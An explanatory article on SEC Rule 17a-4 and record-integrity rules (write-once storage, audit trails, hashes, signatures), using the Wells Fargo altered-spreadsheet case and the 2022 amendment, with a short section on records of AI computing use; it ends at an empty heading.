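# Prescriptive and technology-neutral rules for record integrity: SEC Rule 17a-4 and records of AI computing

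## What is a record-integrity rule, and what kinds are there?

A record-integrity rule legally requires a firm to keep its records in a way that lets a regulator trust them later. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered since its creation, or if a checker can at least detect any alteration. Many laws specify which records a firm must make and how long it must keep each one (the retention period). Integrity rules add to those duties because the firm that keeps the records is usually also the firm under examination, and examiners often arrive years after the event.

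A case at the brokerage firm Wells Fargo Advisors shows the examiner's problem. On September 2, 2010, news broke that the investment firm 3G Capital would buy Burger King. That day Judy Wolf, a compliance consultant at Wells Fargo, checked who had bought Burger King securities through Wells Fargo before the news. One Miami broker and three of his customers held the four largest positions. She closed the review with "no findings" and noted it in a spreadsheet. Two years later the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, sued the broker for insider trading, and in December 2012 its staff asked Wells Fargo for all its internal reviews of Burger King trading. The page that arrived in January 2013 mentioned takeover rumors that had circulated for weeks before the announcement, which made her decision look more justified. The staff had to judge whether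 she had written this more than two years earlier.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Judy K. Wolf* (2015), an initial decision by an administrative law judge, Wolf had added two sentences to the spreadsheet at 8:41 on the morning of December 28, 2012. The SEC staff noticed that one of them gave the share price movement on "9/1/12" for a takeover announced in 2010. Wolf first testified that the year was a typing error she had made in 2010. The staff then asked for earlier versions of the file and its metadata (the data a computer keeps about when a file changed and who changed it), and eleven days later Wells Fargo confirmed the alteration. An email Wolf had sent in September 2012 contained the same error, and she accepted that she had probably pasted the sentences from there. She also testified that she did not remember doing it and had not meant to mislead anyone. The judge found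 that she had willfully aided and abetted the firm's violations, but imposed no sanction. Wells Fargo admitted producing the altered document and agreed to a $5 million penalty, which also covered weak controls against insider trading. In the SEC announcement, Daniel Hawke, who headed the agency's Market Abuse Unit, said the document had "interfered with our search for the truth".

Both sides agreed that the law had never required Wells Fargo to keep this spreadsheet, so the SEC's storage requirements did not decide the case. The firm had broken a simpler duty. *In the Matter of Judy K. Wolf* (2014) quotes the SEC's rules, which require firms to furnish "legible, true, complete and current copies" of whatever records the staff request. The staff caught the change because of an error in a date and because the firm happened to have old versions. A record-integrity rule is meant to make catching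 such changes depend less on luck.

### Who makes and enforces the rules

Wells Fargo Advisors was a broker-dealer, a firm whose business is trading securities for customers (as a broker) or for its own account (as a dealer). The SEC writes the federal record rules for such firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory body under SEC oversight, does much of the routine examining, and the SEC identifies it as the examining authority for most broker-dealers. A separate federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates futures and most swaps and has its own record rule.

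Rule 17a-4 is the SEC's main rule on keeping records. The current version, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a broker-dealer to keep its daily record of trades for at least six years and its business communications for at least three. Examiners rely heavily on these records. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003), an interpretation of the rule, calls them "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with securities law.

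### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Protecting a record can refer to any of four aims, and the Wells Fargo spreadsheet met or failed each one separately.

Preventing alteration means that nobody can change the record. The spreadsheet didn't prevent it, since Wolf could type into the cell. Detecting alteration means that a later reader can find out that somebody changed the record. Here the metadata revealed the change, after a wrong date gave the staff a reason to ask for it. Recovering the original is a further step, because the staff could know that a page changed in December 2012 and still need the earlier versions to see what it contained in 2010.

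The remaining aim is that the entry was true when somebody made it. Wolf testified that she had read about the takeover rumors in September 2010 and had only failed to write them down. Flawless storage of the 2010 spreadsheet would have shown what she wrote that day, but not what she had read. It also could not have made a careless review careful. Integrity rules mostly leave this aim to other law, such as the prohibitions on fraud and the duty to make accurate books. This limit is easy to forget when a vendor or a regulator describes a storage system as ensuring "reliable" records.

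### Four tools, and what each one does

WORM (write once, read many) is storage in which nobody can overwrite, change or erase a record during its retention period. A write-once optical disk does this physically, but software can do it too. In 2003 the SEC described systems that attach an expiry date to each record on an ordinary magnetic disk and block every attempt to change or delete it before then. WORM prevents alteration of the stored record, and it also allows recovery because the original is still there. Detection requires somebody to compare the locked copy with the version the firm handed over, which seems to be uncommon. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) acknowledges that SEC staff typically do not ask for records from the WORM system unless they suspect alteration.

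WORM storage also protects a record only once it is locked. If the Wells Fargo spreadsheet had first entered such storage in January 2013, the system would have preserved the altered version.

An audit trail is a time-stamped history of who or what created, changed or deleted a record, from which the original can be rebuilt. Tracked changes in a word processor are a simple example. The reader can see what was inserted, by whom and when, and can restore the old text. An audit trail helps people detect changes and recover the original without preventing edits. In the Wells Fargo case, it would have shown two new sentences, Wolf's name and the time of 8:41. But a person who can edit both the record and its history can hide what happened. The Drug Enforcement Administration, the US agency that controls the supply of narcotics and other restricted drugs, addresses this in its rule for pharmacy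 software, the eCFR's *Pharmacy application requirements*. Pharmacists may annotate or alter a prescription record, but the software must prevent any modification of the audit records.

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a published formula computes from data of any length. Changing a single comma in the data gives a different hash, so anyone who noted a file's hash in 2010 can check whether the file has changed by computing its hash today and comparing the two. A hash can reveal a change, but the original text cannot be recovered from it, which is why the SEC refused to accept this kind of "finger print" as a substitute for WORM. Even detection works only if the old hash is kept somewhere the person making the change cannot reach. Tamper-evident logs, which are built so that alterations can be detected afterwards, largely address this problem.

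A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from data with a secret key. Other people can use the matching public key to check who signed and detect changes to the data. The legal definition in US food and drug regulations, as reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *21 CFR Part 11 Regulation*, also covers both the signer's identity and the integrity of the data. A signature gives much less protection against the signer. An employee who holds the key can alter a page and sign it again, and the new page will pass the check. Detecting the change would then require the earlier signed version or an independent note of the date.

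None of the four tools ensures that an entry is true, but comparing the entry with something outside the record sometimes helps. The Drug Enforcement Administration's rule for electronic drug orders, the eCFR's *Requirements for systems used to process digitally signed orders*, requires the receiving software to check both integrity and content. The software must reject an order that has changed in transmission, and it must check the substances ordered against those the buyer's registration allows. The content check works because there is a separate list to check against, and no such list exists for a compliance officer's memory of what she read.

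### Three ways to word the duty

A regulator that knows which aims it wants still has to decide how to put the duty into words.

A technology-specific rule, also called a prescriptive rule, names the medium, device or algorithm. Under the drug-order rule in the eCFR, for example, the methods that the software uses for signing and hashing "must be compliant with FIPS 186-2 and FIPS 180-2". FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standards, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology issues, and the last digit marks the edition. Compliance is fairly simple to check, since the software either implements the named standard or does not. But the rule keeps citing the same edition until someone amends it. The agency that issued this rule cites FIPS 186-3 and 180-3 in its eCFR text for pharmacies, so it holds two groups of users to different editions of the same standards.

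A testable-outcome rule states a specific result that an examiner can check and leaves the means open. One example is the audit trail that Rule 17a-4 now lets broker-dealers use instead of WORM (FINRA, 2022). Under the eCFR wording, the audit trail must "permit re-creation of the original record if it is modified or deleted". An examiner can test this by picking a modified record and asking the firm for the original. The SEC put the WORM requirement in the same class because it also sets a result that someone can test.

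A general-principle rule requires authentic and reliable records, or suitable controls, without setting a specific test. The CFTC's version, in the eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production*, requires firms to establish "appropriate systems and controls that ensure the authenticity and reliability of electronic regulatory records". An examiner must judge what is appropriate for each firm, and two examiners may reasonably disagree. Several trade groups and firms urged the SEC to adopt this model because it would leave them room for new technology. The SEC answered that such a duty might add nothing to existing law, because a firm that must be able to produce its original records already needs systems good enough to do so. That is a fair point about the text, but a general duty may still matter in practice if it leads examiners to check a firm's controls before any records go missing.

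Suppose one rule of each kind had covered the Wells Fargo spreadsheet. Under the SEC's audit-trail wording, the firm would have been in breach as soon as it could not show the September 2010 text on request. Under the CFTC's wording, the argument would have been about whether an editable spreadsheet, with some old versions available, counts as an appropriate system for a compliance log. Wolf could have complied with a rule that prescribed a signature algorithm and still changed the page, unless the firm also had a duty to keep the earlier signed versions.

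### Why "prescriptive or technology-neutral" is a scale

Writers on regulation often distinguish prescriptive rules from technology-neutral ones, which neither require nor favor a particular technology. The distinction is useful but too coarse, because it merges how exactly a rule specifies the result with how exactly it specifies the means. A rule can be strict about one and leave the other open. For example, the drug-order rule names specific algorithms, but it also requires a system clock within five minutes of official US time. That requirement specifies the result exactly and leaves the choice of clock to the firm.

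The SEC's audit-trail option is similar to the clock requirement. It lists what the history must contain (every modification and deletion, the date and time, and the identity of any person who made the change) but does not prescribe the system's design. The WORM option is harder to classify. The phrase "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format" names no device, but it rules out any system that lets users overwrite a record, however well the system tracks the change. The SEC has also conceded that it drafted the rule in 1997 with optical disks in mind, although it meant the rule to be neutral.

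Most regulations mix the three kinds of rule, so the labels fit single clauses better than whole regulations. The SEC's audit-trail paragraph, the standard example of a testable outcome, also requires any other information needed "to ensure the authenticity and reliability of the record", which is very close to the CFTC's general principle. The eCFR text of the CFTC rule requires an up-to-date inventory of the systems that hold information needed to access the records, which an examiner can check off a list. It also treats data on how and when an electronic record was created or modified as part of the record, so metadata like that in the Wells Fargo case would fall under it.

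People also disagree about which rules are technology-neutral. The CFTC's *Recordkeeping*, the 2017 release that introduced its rule's present wording, described the change as making the form of records "technology neutral". The Financial Services Institute, a trade association, denied that the SEC's audit-trail option was neutral, because it requires a firm's software to have particular functions. The SEC maintained that it had prescribed an outcome and no particular technology. Both descriptions of the text are accurate, and the dispute is over whether requiring a demanding enough outcome amounts to prescribing how to achieve it.

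### Records of AI computing

The same drafting problem arises for compute operators, the companies that run data centers or clusters large enough to train or serve advanced AI models. A compute record states who used this computing power, when, on which hardware and for how much work. An entry might state that a certain customer ran several thousand chips for six weeks. A regulator who wants to know years later whether that customer trained a model above a given size may have little else to go on, because the chips will by then be running other jobs. The operator's own administrators can often edit or delete the logs, and the operator may be the very company that trained the model. In both respects, its position is much like that of a broker-dealer toward the SEC. The four aims also apply to compute records, but the truth of the entry is likely to be a larger worry than it is for a trade.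 The counterparty to a trade has its own record of the price and quantity, but a job that an operator runs for itself on its own machines may have no counterparty. If the metering software undercounts the work, WORM storage will preserve the wrong number for the whole retention period.

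## What did the SEC's write-once rule require, and how did it age?

Rule 17a-4 dates from 1939, and the SEC has had to reconsider its wording almost every time firms wanted to keep records on a new medium. The first version required paper for the first two years of the retention period and microfilm after that. In 1970 the SEC let firms put records on microfilm immediately. Brokerage back offices were automating, and their systems could transfer records to film faster and much more cheaply than to paper, according to the SEC's *Commission Guidance to Broker-Dealers on the Use of Electronic Storage Media* (2001). A firm that used film had to keep equipment for reading and copying it, index it so that an examiner could find a given record at once, and store a second copy elsewhere. These conditions dealt with access and loss but did not specify how to stop anyone from altering a record.

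Even the word "microfilm" in the 1970 text needed interpreting. In 1979, SEC staff confirmed in a letter that it covered microfiche, which holds the same kind of miniature photographs on flat sheets instead of reels.

### The optical disk letter of 1993

The securities industry itself proposed the write-once requirement. In 1991 the Securities Industry Association, which represented broker-dealers, asked the SEC to permit electronic storage. The next year it asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter on optical disks. In such a letter, the staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against a practice if firms meet certain conditions. The association proposed a list of conditions, including that the storage be non-rewriteable and non-erasable. It expected firms to save a good deal of money by giving up microfilm.

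The staff agreed on June 18, 1993, in a letter reprinted in FINRA's *SEC Permits Use of Optical Storage Technology for Records Retention* (1993). According to the letter, a laser wrote to the disks by heating spots on a metallic film, which permanently changed how they reflected light. A weaker laser later read the changed and unchanged spots as ones and zeros. The staff wrote that nobody could then modify or remove the information "without detection", which is more careful than claiming that nobody could do it at all.

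The letter set ten conditions, and the non-rewriteable format was part of one. Many of the others dealt with access. Manufacturers had not yet agreed on standards, so an examiner's equipment might not be able to read a firm's disks. Firms therefore had to keep readers and printers available, index every disk, store duplicates off-site, and find an outside party who could download the records if the firm did not. The staff also did not let firms store paper order tickets on the disks, because forged handwriting is harder to spot in a scanned image.

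### What the 1997 rule required

The SEC proposed a permanent rule in July 1993 that named optical disks, and received thirteen comment letters. Several commenters pointed out that the SEC had described only one way of writing to such a disk (burning a pattern into metal) and asked whether others would count. A few wanted the rule to allow optical tape. In 1996 the Securities Industry Association was still asking whether a CD-ROM was an optical disk. The SEC (1997) responded by removing optical disks from the main requirement. Firms could now use "any digital storage medium or system" that preserved the records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format".

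That clause is the WORM requirement. The rule attached a number of other duties to it:

- The storage system had to verify automatically that it was recording accurately. This matters a great deal on a write-once disk, where a bad copy is as permanent as a good one.
- Each disk or other unit needed a serial number, and the information on it needed a time and date. Without these, a firm could burn a new disk with changed contents and throw the old one away.
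- The firm had to store a duplicate of each record separately, on any medium that the rule allowed, and index both copies.
- An audit system had to log who entered records and who changed them.
- The firm had to notify its examining authority before it began. For anything other than optical disks, a category that included CD-ROMs, it had to give at least 90 days' notice. It also had to supply a statement, its own or an expert's, that the storage met the conditions.
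- The firm had to keep the information needed to open the files up to date, or else lodge the file formats and source code with an escrow agent.
- If a firm kept some or all of its records only in electronic form, at least one third party able to download them had to promise the regulators in writing that it would do so.

The audit system in this list had to do less than the audit trail that the SEC accepted as an alternative to WORM in 2022. The SEC did not specify what the audit system had to contain, but expected it to record names and identify the documents changed. The system did not have to let anyone rebuild an earlier version of a document, because the write-once disk would still hold that version.

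The escrow and third-party duties covered cases where a firm had closed or would not cooperate. The association objected that the two overlapped, but the SEC kept both, with the third party as a backup. In 1997 an outside party with its own access to the records looked like a safeguard. But when the SEC wrote rules for another group of firms in 2019, it left out the third-party duty, citing comments that giving an outsider access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats".

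### How neutral was the text?

The SEC said in 1997 that it was setting standards for storage "instead of specifying the type of storage technology that may be used". The SEC (2021) repeated that it had meant the rule to be technology-neutral, but added that it had been "guided by the predominant electronic storage method at that time", meaning various kinds of optical disk.

The wording supports both statements. The main clause names no device, but the notice period favored optical disk over everything else, and the serial-number requirement assumed storage that came in separate physical units. The SEC (2022) later explained that this requirement applied only to systems that used optical disks. The 1997 text also required firms to provide "any facsimile enlargement" on request, a phrase left over from microfilm. The other acceptable technologies the SEC listed in 1997, such as optical tape,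 were all physical media sold in write-once versions. *SEC rule changes*, an article in the trade magazine KMWorld, advised readers that the amendment "still effectively limits" a broker-dealer to optical imaging.

The rule aged most visibly in these details. *SEC Proposes Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2021), a summary by the law firm Dechert, describes optical disks as technologically obsolete. The main clause lasted longer because it described a property that newer products could also have, though it still needed three official interpretations.

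### The 2001 guidance: defending the label

The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 lets anyone who must keep a record of a transaction keep it electronically, as long as the electronic record is accurate and remains accessible to everyone entitled to see it. An agency can interpret this requirement for its own rules, but only after finding, among other things, that its methods do not require or favor a specific technology and are substantially equivalent to what it requires for paper.

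The SEC found in 2001 that Rule 17a-4 met the Act's requirements. Its main argument on technology, repeated from 1997, was that firms could use any medium that met the rule's standards. Its fallback was that the Act lets an agency set performance standards for the accuracy and integrity of records even if they require a specific technology, provided that the standards serve an important governmental objective and are substantially related to it. The fallback suggests that, four years after adopting the rule, the SEC could not count on every reader to find it neutral, though it was not an admission that the rule wasn't neutral, since lawyers routinely argue in the alternative.

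Stuart Kaswell, general counsel of the Securities Industry Association, objected to the rule on the industry's behalf in a letter to SEC officials, *SEC Record Storage Rule* (2003). He pointed out that the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on the Act listed WORM as an example of a specific technology. He also objected that the SEC had never prescribed a format for paper, although anyone can print a replacement page and put it in a file. The SEC had reasoned that paper and film hold an exact image of the original entry, while electronic media hold it in digital form and so need a rule to keep it fixed.

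There was a reason to treat paper and electronic records differently. Paper files can be substituted, as Kaswell said, but replacing them is slow, while a single command can rewrite thousands of database entries. The SEC also had some support in Congress, since Representative Dingell had said during the debate that its non-rewriteable requirement was consistent with the Act. The disagreement over neutrality was hard to settle in 2001 because the SEC could truthfully say that it required a result rather than a device, but only a few vendors sold anything that achieved that result.

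### The 2003 and 2019 interpretations: from disks to software

Vendors soon offered magnetic disks with built-in locks and expiry dates. The disks were rewriteable, but nobody could switch the locks off. Broker-dealers asked the SEC's staff whether these disks met the rule's requirement for a non-rewriteable format. In May 2003 the SEC answered that a firm could comply by using "integrated hardware and software control codes" that prevented overwriting for the required period.

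In the same release, the SEC said that passwords, approval procedures and other controls outside the storage itself did not qualify. These controls make it less likely that somebody will change a record, but a person who has the password still can. The SEC also rejected hashes in that passage.

The new reading was possible because the 1997 text used the word "format" rather than "disk". A format can be a property of the recording surface or of how a whole system behaves, and the SEC chose the second meaning. But the wording left firms uncertain for six years, during which the safe choice was to buy optical disks.

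This interpretation also introduced a risk that burned disks, which have no expiry dates, did not carry. If someone typed three months instead of three years, the newer systems would stop protecting records that the law still required firms to keep. The SEC therefore expected senior managers to approve the firm's retention settings, and it recommended that any record entered without a date be kept permanently by default. Firms also had to be able to hold records past their expiry dates, for example after a subpoena.

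The SEC's 2003 interpretation was meant to free the rule from dependence on one technology. But it described the systems of the time as integrated hardware and software, and firms began to read that description as a new technological requirement. Whether a system that relied on software alone could comply remained unsettled until 2019, when the SEC stated that "a software solution" would do if it prevented overwriting and erasure for the required period.

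Relying on software alone also makes compliance with the rule harder to check. An examiner can establish that a disk is write-once by looking at the product, but to establish that software prevents every change, the examiner has to know who administers the underlying machine and whether that person can bypass the software. Kaswell raised this problem in 2003, when he wrote that a protective feature means little "as long as there is at least one engineer alive" who can override it. He used this point to argue that the SEC should stop regulating storage formats. That seems too strong, because a control that only a specialist can override still stops most people who would like to change a record, although how much protection it gives depends on who the specialist works for.

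The SEC's 2019 statement interpreted the WORM requirement for broker-dealers, but it appeared in a release setting record rules for dealers in security-based swaps, which are derivatives tied to securities such as a single company's stock or debt. In 2014 the SEC had proposed applying the requirement to those dealers too. In 2019 it left the requirement out of their rule, partly because many of them might have had to build new systems at substantial cost. It also replaced the phrase "electronic storage media" with "electronic storage system" in their rule, to make clear that no particular medium was necessary.

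Under all three interpretations, the required result was still that nobody could overwrite a record during its retention period. A system that allowed overwriting but kept every earlier version could not qualify until the 2022 amendment.

### Two systems for the same records

Each trade changes a customer's holdings and the firm's own positions, so a broker-dealer's working systems must be able to overwrite old figures. Firms therefore kept a live system for daily work and copied records from it into WORM storage for the SEC. *SEC Announces Long-Awaited Updates to Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, says that broker-dealers typically needed two separate systems. American Funds Distributors, which sells mutual funds, told the SEC that it transferred many of its records to a WORM system that was harder to use than its staff's working systems.

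The duplication was already common in 2003, though the main complaint then was speed. The Securities Industry Association reported in a letter that one member firm, with 3,200 email accounts, needed 25 minutes to copy a day's email to WORM disks and one second to copy it to its other storage. That ratio of 1,500 to 1 may be unreliable, because a footnote in the same letter gives another estimate from a member firm that WORM disks were ten times slower. A delay of 25 minutes a day is also not much of a backlog. The association's argument about retrieval is more convincing. The largest machines held 250 or more disks but could read only six at once, so a firm whose staff needed frequent access had to keep a second copy on faster storage.

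The SEC's 2003 interpretation let firms use ordinary magnetic disks, but they still needed a second system for the locked copies. Reinterpreting the rule could deal with the obsolescence of optical disks, but no interpretation of "non-rewriteable" could make the rule fit a database that changes with every trade, because the rule assumed that a firm finishes a record and then files it, like a letter or an order ticket. The requirement has held up better for records that do have a final form. In 2022 the SEC still suggested that WORM storage may suit emails, which had caused the most trouble in 2003.

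Examiners mostly used data from the live systems too. The investment firm Fidelity told the SEC that examiners typically asked for customized extracts from the systems where the data originated, because WORM records were not easy to search. The SEC accepted this account and acknowledged that firms generally answered requests from their business systems.

### The exception for suspected alteration

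SEC staff did want the WORM copy when they suspected that somebody had altered a record. The rule exists for that situation, so the small number of ordinary requests is a poor measure of the locked copies' value. A firm might need its locked copy only once in ten years, but that copy could decide the case. Employees who know that the copy exists may also be less likely to alter records, and a count of requests would not capture that effect.

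The exception depends on staff having a reason to suspect alteration, but they will have been reading the live version, which is the one a dishonest employee would have changed. In the Wells Fargo case, staff became suspicious because one sentence contained the wrong year. If the year had been right, even a perfect WORM copy might have gone unread. The 1997 rule required firms to check that their systems recorded accurately, but not to compare live records with locked ones afterwards. Comparing even a small random sample would have made the locked copies useful for detecting alteration. Without such comparisons, they mainly helped investigators who were already suspicious to recover the original records.

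The industry also argued that WORM storage protects a record only once it is locked. In 2001 the SEC justified the rule by citing two enforcement cases, against Del Mar Financial Services and A.S. Goldmen, as examples of broker-dealers improperly altering or destroying records. Employees in such cases had changed or destroyed order tickets and similar papers to push the firm's losses onto customers or to hide fraud. Kaswell replied that neither case involved an allegation that the storage medium had helped the wrongdoers, and that tampering can happen before a document is archived. His reply is a good one for those two cases, but it leaves out the employee who wants to change an old record after an investigation has begun, when locked storage is most useful.

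It is unclear how often this happens. The SEC described the exception in two sentences in 2022 and did not say how many investigations a WORM copy had settled. The case for keeping an unaltered original where the firm cannot easily reach it therefore rests mostly on reasoning, though that reasoning is sound. The case for keeping the original in a separate system that nobody otherwise uses is weaker, and in 2021 the SEC proposed to stop requiring such a system.

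### The 2016 enforcement cases

On December 21, 2016, FINRA announced that it had fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for not keeping electronic records in WORM format. *FINRA's 12 Fines of Christmas* (ThinkAdvisor, 2016) lists units of Wells Fargo, RBC Capital Markets, LPL Financial and SunTrust Robinson Humphrey among them. The failure affected millions of records at each firm and hundreds of millions at some, in most cases for prolonged periods. FINRA also found weak procedures and supervision at every firm, and three had failed to keep certain required records at all. The firms settled without admitting or denying the charges. *FINRA Penalizes Firms $14.4 Million for Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (Burns, Gray and Hanniford, 2016) notes that FINRA found violations of both the SEC's record rules and its own rules on supervision.

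FINRA's announcement describes no altered records. The firms had broken a preventive rule, which a regulator is entitled to enforce before any harm occurs. But the cases are evidence about compliance with the WORM rule, and they do not show how much tampering it prevents.

These failures are also consistent with examiners seldom opening the stored records. Large, well-staffed firms kept huge numbers of records in the wrong format for long stretches, and somebody would probably have noticed sooner if examiners had regularly asked for WORM copies. This is an inference, because FINRA did not explain how it discovered the failures. A defender of the rule could argue from their scale that firms neglected a basic safeguard until fines made them take it seriously. A critic could argue that a rule this many competent firms break must be badly suited to how they work.

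FINRA also gave a newer reason for the requirement, citing increasingly aggressive attempts to hack into stores of financial data. Storage that nobody can overwrite makes it harder for an intruder to change or destroy records. The rule had gained this use since 1997, when the SEC's reasons for it concerned what firms and their employees might do, not outside attackers.

### The 2017 petition

On November 14, 2017, five trade associations petitioned the SEC to replace the WORM requirement with "principles-based requirements" like those the CFTC had adopted earlier that year, when it dropped its own WORM rule. The petitioners were the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, the Financial Services Roundtable, the Futures Industry Association, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association and the Financial Services Institute. They filed an addendum on May 24, 2018.

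These associations represented the firms that paid for the second system, so they had an interest in calling WORM storage "costly, outmoded, and inefficient." "Outmoded" is a fair description of optical disks, but less so of the requirement, which firms had been able to meet with magnetic disks since 2003. The petition also complained, correctly, that a firm could not restart its business from WORM copies after a disaster, but the rule was never meant for that. Members' report that SEC and FINRA staff did not typically ask for records from WORM storage carries more weight, because the SEC later conceded the same about its own staff, even though this weakened the case for its rule.

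The petition showed that firms were maintaining a duplicate system that few people used. Its remedy, a general duty to have appropriate controls, would end the duplication, but so would a narrower rule that let firms keep records in their live systems as long as they could always reproduce the original. The industry came close to suggesting such a rule in 2003, when Kaswell's letter asked for "a document integrity rule, as opposed to a storage technology rule", under which firms would follow reasonable procedures. He listed several features that larger firms might use, including an automatic log of every change to a document from its creation.

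The SEC did not act on the petition at first. In 2019 it left any change to the WORM requirement for a separate rulemaking on electronic storage. It opened that rulemaking in November 2021, proposing to keep WORM and allow the audit trail as an alternative.

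## What did the SEC change in 2022, and is the new option technology-neutral?

The SEC adopted the audit-trail option on October 12, 2022, and broker-dealers had until May 3, 2023 to comply with the amended rule. A firm with electronic records must now use WORM storage, a system that keeps an audit trail, or a mix of the two. The SEC suggested, for example, that a firm might leave its old records in WORM storage and use an audit trail for new ones.

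Security-based swap dealers that have no banking regulator must also make this choice. The SEC had left them out of the WORM requirement in 2019, so the amendment added a duty for these dealers, of which the SEC counted only two.

### What the audit trail must contain

Under the final text, the system must keep a "complete time-stamped audit trail" for the whole retention period. The trail has to include:

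- all modifications and deletions of the record or any part of it
- the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- the identity of the individual who took the action, "if applicable"
- any other information that the firm needs to keep the trail in a way that "maintains security, signatures, and data", so that the record is authentic and reliable and the firm can re-create the original

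The last item matters most. A log could show that user 4471 changed a quantity on Thursday at 4:05 p.m. without showing the old quantity. On a literal reading, that log might satisfy the first three items, but it would fail the fourth because nobody could rebuild the original from it.

Some duties apply under both options. The system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. It must also be able to export a record both in a form that people can read and in a "reasonably usable electronic format", which in practice means one that common software can search and sort. The SEC refused a commenter's request for a list of acceptable formats because the listed formats could become obsolete. It dropped the duty to notify the examining authority before using electronic storage, and the option of placing source code with an escrow agent.

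### What the SEC cut from its proposal

The 2021 proposal would have required firms to re-create "interim iterations of the record" as well as the original. Commenters asked where a record's history would begin. RegEd, a compliance software company, gave the example of a blotter, the daily record in which a broker-dealer itemizes its purchases and sales of securities. Firms add entries to it throughout the day, and a draft may never become an official record. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) warned that a system might not be able to reproduce every version of a record that had changed several times.

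The SEC answered that it had not meant to create new kinds of records. The audit trail applies to the final record that the rules already require. For a blotter, this is the daily record, so the firm doesn't need to keep a history of how the day's information built up. The SEC deleted the phrase about interim iterations to make this clear.

The SEC deleted the phrase because it covered drafts, but the phrase also covered intermediate versions of a final record that is changed more than once. Suppose somebody changes a final entry from 1,000 shares to 10,000 and then to 5,000. The firm must still be able to recreate the original entry of 1,000. The adopted text does not expressly require it to recreate the entry of 10,000, although a log of all modifications will usually contain that figure.

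The proposal would also have required the date and time of "operator entries", and the individual's identity in every case. National Regulatory Services, a compliance consultancy, pointed out that many systems record a user's identifier instead of a name, and that changes are often made by an automated process rather than a person. The SEC removed "operator entries", added "if applicable" to the identity requirement, and accepted identifiers in place of names. The date and time of automated actions must still be recorded.

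The SEC also removed the word "computer" from its definition of an electronic recordkeeping system. The proposed definition described a system that "requires a computer to access the records". SIFMA said that this wording might not be technology-neutral in the future, and Amazon's cloud business agreed. Under the adopted definition, the system must preserve records digitally in a way that lets people view and download them. The change will probably never decide a case, but it shows that the SEC took seriously the criticism that it had assumed a particular machine in its 1997 text.

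### Who must be able to produce the records

In 2021 the SEC proposed that a senior officer, instead of an outside party, should promise regulators access to a firm's records. The officer would have needed to be able to reach every record without relying on colleagues. *SEC Proposes Alternative to WORM* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, objected that firms do not operate that way and cited the principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access that the job requires. Such broad access could also weaken record integrity, since someone with credentials for every system may be able to alter the records.

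The final rule lets an executive officer make the promise. The officer can name up to two deputies and three specialists to help carry it out, but remains responsible for it. Firms can still use the outside party instead. FINRA had told the SEC that it could get records from this party when a broker-dealer refused to hand them over.

Cloud storage companies said they could not promise to produce broker-dealers' records, because they often hold encrypted files that only the customer can open. Since the 2022 change, they may instead promise to help regulators gain access and not to block it, as long as the broker-dealer can reach the records without the provider's help. The SEC estimated that 500 broker-dealers would need such a promise, from five providers.

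### One blotter entry under each option

Suppose a customer buys 1,000 shares on Monday and the day's blotter records the purchase. On Thursday an employee changes the entry to 10,000, and an examiner arrives a year later.

If the firm uses WORM, it copied Monday's blotter into locked storage on Monday night, but its working system now shows 10,000. An examiner who asks for trading data in the usual way gets an extract from the working system and sees 10,000. If something else makes her suspicious, she asks for the locked copy and sees the original figure of 1,000, but she may not learn who changed the entry or when. The SEC kept its 1997 requirement that firms using WORM log changes, but this requirement covers records in the WORM system and may not cover changes in the working system.

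If the firm uses an audit trail, it needs only one system. The entry shows 10,000 shares, and its history shows that the order software created it on Monday with 1,000 and that user 4471 changed it on Thursday afternoon. But the SEC confirmed that a firm does not have to hand over a trail unless staff request it, so an examiner who asks only for the blotter will see 10,000 and no sign of a change, as she would under WORM.

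The audit trail makes a routine check much easier. Because the firm must be able to supply the trail in a form software can sort, an examiner could ask for every blotter entry that changed after its day had closed and start with the largest changes. Under WORM, she would have to match two systems entry by entry.

If the employee had instead raised the figure to 10,000 at noon on Monday, before the daily record was final, the blotter's audit trail would probably not have to show the change, given the SEC's reasoning about interim versions. WORM would not reveal the change either, because the firm would have locked the false figure that night. The examiner would have to find the discrepancy by checking another record, such as the order ticket or the customer's confirmation.

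Now suppose a database administrator makes the change on Thursday, and he can write to the history as well as the blotter. He sets the quantity to 10,000 and alters the creation entry to match. When the examiner asks for the blotter and its trail, she sees a purchase of 10,000 shares that appears unchanged since Monday. She asks the firm to re-create the original, and its staff produce a record showing 10,000 in good faith, so the system appears to pass the test. Under WORM, the administrator could have changed the working system just as easily, but the locked copy would still show 1,000 unless he also controlled that storage.

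### Do the words on security and signatures close the gap?

The rule clearly prohibits what the administrator did. A trail that omits a change is not "complete", so the firm is in breach as soon as he edits it. An enforcement lawyer could also cite the duty to maintain security, because a firm that let one person rewrite both a record and its history would find it hard to argue that it had kept the trail securely.

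But nothing in the rule's text would necessarily reveal the edit. The rule does not require a firm to separate the people who run the system from the people who can alter its history, or to keep a copy of the trail where the administrator cannot reach it. "Signatures" might mean digital signatures on the log entries or the approvals that many business records already carry, and the SEC's discussion of the audit trail does not explain the word. The automatic verification duty concerns whether the system captures a record accurately when it arrives. A backup helps if it preserves an older copy, but one that mirrors the live system will copy the false history.

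Rule 17a-4 also has no equivalent of the Drug Enforcement Administration's requirement that pharmacy software prevent any modification of the audit records.

In 2022 the SEC confirmed that its 2003 and 2019 interpretations of WORM "are not relevant to the audit-trail requirement". A firm may therefore be able to protect its audit trail with passwords and approval procedures, which the SEC refused to accept for WORM.

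The SEC designed the audit trail to provide "the same level of protection" as WORM. It probably does so against an ordinary employee who changes an entry through the firm's software, and it gives the examiner more information. The protection is weaker against a system administrator unless the firm does more than the rule specifies, for instance by using cryptography to make changes to the log detectable.

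### How testable is the outcome?

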